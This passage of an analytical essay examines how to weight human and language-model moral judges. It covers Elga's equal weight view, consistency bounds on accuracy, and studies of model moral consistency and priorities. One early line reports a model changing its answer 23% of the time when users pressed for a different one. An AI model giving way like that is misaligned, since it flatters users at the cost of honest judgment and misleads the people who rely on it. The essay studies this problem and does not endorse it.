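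This evidence is only as good as the changes of mind behind it. Jeremy Bentham on animals and John Stuart Mill on women look ahead of their time because many people now accept their views, but most of their contemporaries would have judged those views wrong. A language model's changes of mind are even weaker evidence. Before retraining, the model that Mytsyk and colleagues studied changed its answer 23% of the time when a user pressed for a different one.

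### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Adam Elga asked in 2007 how far we should defer to someone who disagrees with us. On his "equal weight view", your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right in such a disagreement. If you considered the other person your equal, that chance is 50%.

Elga supports this with an example about a horse race. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed. After many races, that friend would be almost certain of being the better judge without ever having learned who won, which Elga finds absurd.

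The view seems to require us to give up most controversial opinions, since thoughtful people disagree with nearly all of them. Elga answers with the case of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have already argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may ever stop treating a dying baby, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of this, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. She therefore doesn't consider Beth an equal on the subject and can keep her own opinion.

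Ann's rating of Beth thus already reflects most of their dispute. Suppose they gave opposite answers to eight of ten related yes-or-no questions. Each trusts her own answers and so gives the other two out of ten. The usual formula then assigns the other's judgment a weight of −1.39, so each becomes more confident on hearing that the other disagrees. Elga accepts that this can happen. Exactly one of them is right on each of the eight disputed questions, so their scores on those questions must add up to eight, but their answers don't show how many each got right.

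Elga considers the objection that Ann isn't entitled to assume her own answers when she judges Beth's reliability. Perhaps she should treat abortion and all the related questions as one large dispute, and set aside her views on all of them. He replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth. Even knowing that Beth is good at mathematics wouldn't help, because Ann has also set aside her beliefs about which skills make someone good at ethics. This reply stops the equal weight view from forcing Ann to suspend judgment, but it gives her no reason to rate Beth low, and without a definite opinion of Beth she can't give Beth's judgment a definite weight.

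Elga's horse race example also counts against Ann. She has noticed a series of disagreements, assumed that Beth made most of the mistakes, and concluded that she herself is the better judge. If she once considered Beth her equal, this is the same reasoning that Elga calls absurd. Ann needs an earlier reason to trust herself more than Beth, and the description of their case doesn't include one.

In practice, Elga's view means deferring most to people who already agree with us on related questions. He denies that this means ignoring opponents, because we should still listen to their arguments, and few people agree with their political allies on everything. If Ann and Beth disagreed only about abortion and a few closely related issues, he thinks each should give the other's opinion significant weight. But the view lets people with the most distorted outlooks discount their opponents the most,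 even though these people have the most to learn from them.

McGrath (2008, 2011) argued instead that on controversial moral questions we have no reason to think we are less likely to be wrong than our opponents. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* objects that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reject this claim on those two issues. But it is hard to find a reason for rejecting it that opponents could accept before changing their minds about marriage. A panel that weights judges by agreement doesn't look for such a reason, and its majority treats a dissenter as Ann treats Beth.

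### What inconsistency can prove

Consistency seems to avoid this problem, because Ann can check whether Beth contradicts herself without assuming that Beth is wrong about abortion. If a question has one right answer and a rewording leaves it unchanged, two different verdicts can't both be right. A judge whose verdict changes on a share d of the questions must therefore be wrong at least d/2 of the time, averaged over the two versions, so

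average accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2.

A judge's consistency limits how accurate they can be, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. One judge might be right 90% of the time and make random slips, while another is right only 70% of the time because of a fixed bias. If both are asked each yes-or-no question twice, the first gives different answers 18% of the time and the second never does. Judged by consistency alone, the first could be at most 91% accurate and the second could be 100% accurate, so a consistency test ranks the worse judge higher.

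Using these figures as weights could make a panel less accurate. A panel of the biased judge and two independent judges of the other kind is right about 94% of the time when all three have equal weight. If the judges are instead weighted by how often they repeat their own verdicts, the other two get 1.52 each, and the biased judge gets 4.6 after 100 questions, even with smoothing. The biased judge then decides every verdict, and the panel is right 70% of the time.

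Random slips are also easier to correct than bias. If each of the two better judges answered every question three times and the slips were independent, its majority answer would be right 97% of the time. Asking the biased judge repeatedly would not make it more accurate.

### Testing language models for consistency

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early measure of moral consistency that needs no answer key. The researchers had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, such as when it is worth fighting a losing battle. Eleven models answered every version, and a language model then wrote a short "rule of thumb" for each answer, stating the principle behind it.

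The score depends on how similar the rules for one question are in meaning. A program converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. The researchers combine the comparisons using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The printed formula seems to contain a mistake, because identical rules would not get the top score of 1. It works as described if its scaling factor is the average distance between the rules instead of their average similarity. With that change, when the rules are all about equally far apart, the score is 1 minus that distance.

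The highest score was 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than GPT-4. These models are long out of date, but it still matters that the study found no direct relation between consistency and accuracy on two benchmarks with answer keys. A model that answered every version of a question with the same platitude or prejudice would get a perfect score for consistency.

A test can also be too mild to reveal unstable verdicts. In their Reddit study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 37.9% of dilemmas kept their verdicts through small edits but not when someone retold the story from another point of view. In a separate sample, only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three ways of asking, one of which gave the model no instructions. That sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so the figure may differ for a typical mix of dilemmas.

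Some changes of verdict are reasonable, so a changed verdict can show that a judge has made a mistake only if the edit that prompted it should have made no difference. When the researchers added a line in which the narrator admitted having reacted this way before, models blamed the narrator more. A human judge might do the same, because the line adds evidence about the narrator. Adding a claim that the narrator had done nothing wrong also often led models to blame the narrator more.

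*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of consistency. If a judge thinks disloyalty is worse than disrespect for authority, and disrespect is worse than unfairness, it should also think disloyalty is worse than unfairness. A judge can't rank the values without this property, called transitivity. Five models compared pairs of short stories, each about the violation of one value, and chose the morally worse one. Each model saw six sets of stories in both orders, which makes 60 tests in total.

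The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 cases. The model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8 cases. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. The models answered without reasoning first, so they might do better if they reasoned before answering.

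Averaging hid most of this instability. When the researchers averaged each model's choices across its 12 tests, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. An invented example shows how averaging contradictory choices can produce a neat ranking.

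| How often the model picks | First test | Second test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B as worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A as worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first test, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second test reverses all three comparisons. Neither test gives a ranking, but their average clearly puts A first and C last.

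A judge can pass the test and still rank acts badly, as Wasson and colleagues point out. Suppose a judge always calls the act with the richer victim worse. Any set of victims can be put in order of wealth, so the judge's choices are transitive. Paraphrasing a story doesn't change anyone's wealth, so the judge would also pass a test like SaGE's.

We could expose this judge by changing the victim's wealth and keeping everything else the same. But this counts as a test of consistency only if we already believe that wealth shouldn't matter. Most people do, so the test is useful. But people disagree about whether it matters that a victim is a relative, an animal or an unborn child, so using one of those differences as a test means taking a side.

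### Training a model to be more decisive

A model can also become more consistent without becoming a better judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a small Google model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each dilemma could be met separately but not together. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from one ethical perspective, such as utilitarianism. It then compared them in pairs and was rewarded for writing the ones it judged best.

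In a separate test, where people strongly preferred one of two arguments, the untrained model picked the same one 93% of the time, so its preferences weren't arbitrary. That figure leaves out the pairs on which it reached no stable choice. The table shows how training changed the model's answers on other moral tests.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
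| Indirect answers to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model learned to sound more certain, using words like "must" and "should" more often. If each dilemma in the swapping test had one right answer, the model's maximum possible accuracy on that test would have risen from 92.9% to 96.7%. Someone who used these maximums to set the model's weight would have raised it from 2.56 to 3.38, even though the model did slightly worse on the fables, the one test with clearly correct answers.

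Its new consistency didn't extend to other tasks either. When the trained model compared arguments, it reached no stable choice on 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5%. The model was small, and a larger one might respond differently to the same training.

The third row of the table shows how a well-chosen test can expose a bias. If a model tends to side with the narrator, having each party tell the story reveals this because the model agrees with both and so contradicts itself. Swapping the order of the options doesn't reveal it.

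### Same verdict, different reasons

A judge's reasons might provide evidence of its reliability that its verdicts don't. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared people and seven language models on 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of the questions. For some of the questions, people and models also chose the moral principles behind their verdicts, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises.

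The study measures the overlap between two sets of principles by dividing the number that both judges chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one judge cites harm and respect and another cites harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. The table shows the averages.

| Type of question | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
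| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

The models' principles differ from people's, but people also differ a lot from one another. On questions about duties, a model's principles overlapped with a person's only slightly less than another person's did. So unusual principles are a poor reason to lower a model's weight, unless we would also lower the weights of most people. The last column covers all seven models, including some small ones, so the leading models may have been closer to people than its figures show.

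Two judges may condemn the same broken promise on different principles, one because it hurt someone and the other because promises are binding. They will probably disagree about a broken promise that hurt nobody, so their past agreement is a poor guide to new cases.

Reasons are more useful when we can check them without settling the moral question. For example, we can check whether a judge relies on something that didn't happen in the story or gives a reason that supports the opposite verdict. A sound explanation is weaker evidence about the judge's reliability than either error because, according to the study, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

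### Same observations, different priorities

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the qualities judges detect in an answer from the weight they give those qualities. The researchers showed 21 language models 50,013 pairs of answers to general requests, most of which did not raise moral questions. Each model picked the better answer overall and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

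Models that disagreed about the winner still mostly agreed about the attributes. The main analysis left out two models whose choices depended heavily on the order of the answers. When two of the remaining 19 preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of the attributes, compared with 91.9% when they preferred the same one. These figures count only attributes on which both models gave a clear answer in both orders. The 19 models split eight to eleven over two home workout plans, but all of them found one plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

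The researchers then estimated how much each attribute influenced each model's choices. They used a formula in which the probability of choosing answer A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))).

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, the matching w is the importance the judge gives that attribute, and b is the judge's general leaning towards A or B. In the footbridge case, for example, let saving more lives count as +1 for pushing and using a person as a means as −1, with no general leaning. Two judges can agree on every fact about the case, yet one with importance weights of 2 and 1 approves of pushing with probability 73%, and one with weights of 1 and 2 approves with probability 27%.

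The estimated priorities differed between models, but estimates from two halves of the same model's data matched closely, with a reliability of at least 0.91 out of 1. Much of the disagreement between judges is therefore not noise, and a low reliability weight would misdescribe a judge that consistently applies unusual priorities.

Cao and colleagues also changed the priorities without retraining the models. They kept each model's attribute judgments and learned new importance weights from labels showing which answers were better. On new pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, with increases for all 21 models. This method needs labels, so on a moral question it would give the panel whatever priorities the labellers had.

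### When to lower a weight, and whether to raise one

A contradiction can justify lowering a judge's weight, because it limits how accurate the judge can be. Suppose an agreement-based method estimates that a judge is right 95% of the time, which gives a weight of 2.94. If 24% of its yes-or-no verdicts change with a rewording that shouldn't matter, it is right at most 88% of the time, averaged over both wordings, and its weight should be at most 1.99. A personal stake in the outcome or frequent factual errors in the judge's reasons can also justify a reduction, though we can't calculate an exact amount from either. We can recognise all three problems without first deciding who is right about the disputed question. An unusual verdict, principle or priority doesn't justify a reduction on its own.

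However, lowering one judge's weight gives the others more influence. If they have a fixed bias, the panel may get worse, as in the example with two good but inconsistent judges. A safer first step is to ask each judge the same question in several forms and treat contradictory answers as an abstention on that question. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did something similar during training by counting a preference as a tie if it changed with the order of the arguments.

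None of these signs alone justifies raising a judge's weight. A judge with a fixed moral bias can be consistent, have no stake in the outcome and explain its verdicts fluently. It is better evidence if the judge has often persuaded us with arguments that still seem good on reflection, but this depends on our own judgment. Nguyen concludes that someone may reasonably trust an adviser on this basis, but that people with different moral outlooks will never agree on a common list of experts. A developer who raises a model's weight because its arguments are convincing is therefore asking users to trust the developer's moral judgment too.

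The case for raising a judge's weight is stronger on the factual part of a moral question. If a dilemma depends on whether a medicine is dangerous, we can test the judges on medical questions with known answers and give the better ones more influence over that point. The panel can then report what it expects to happen under each option and let the person facing the dilemma decide how much each consequence matters.
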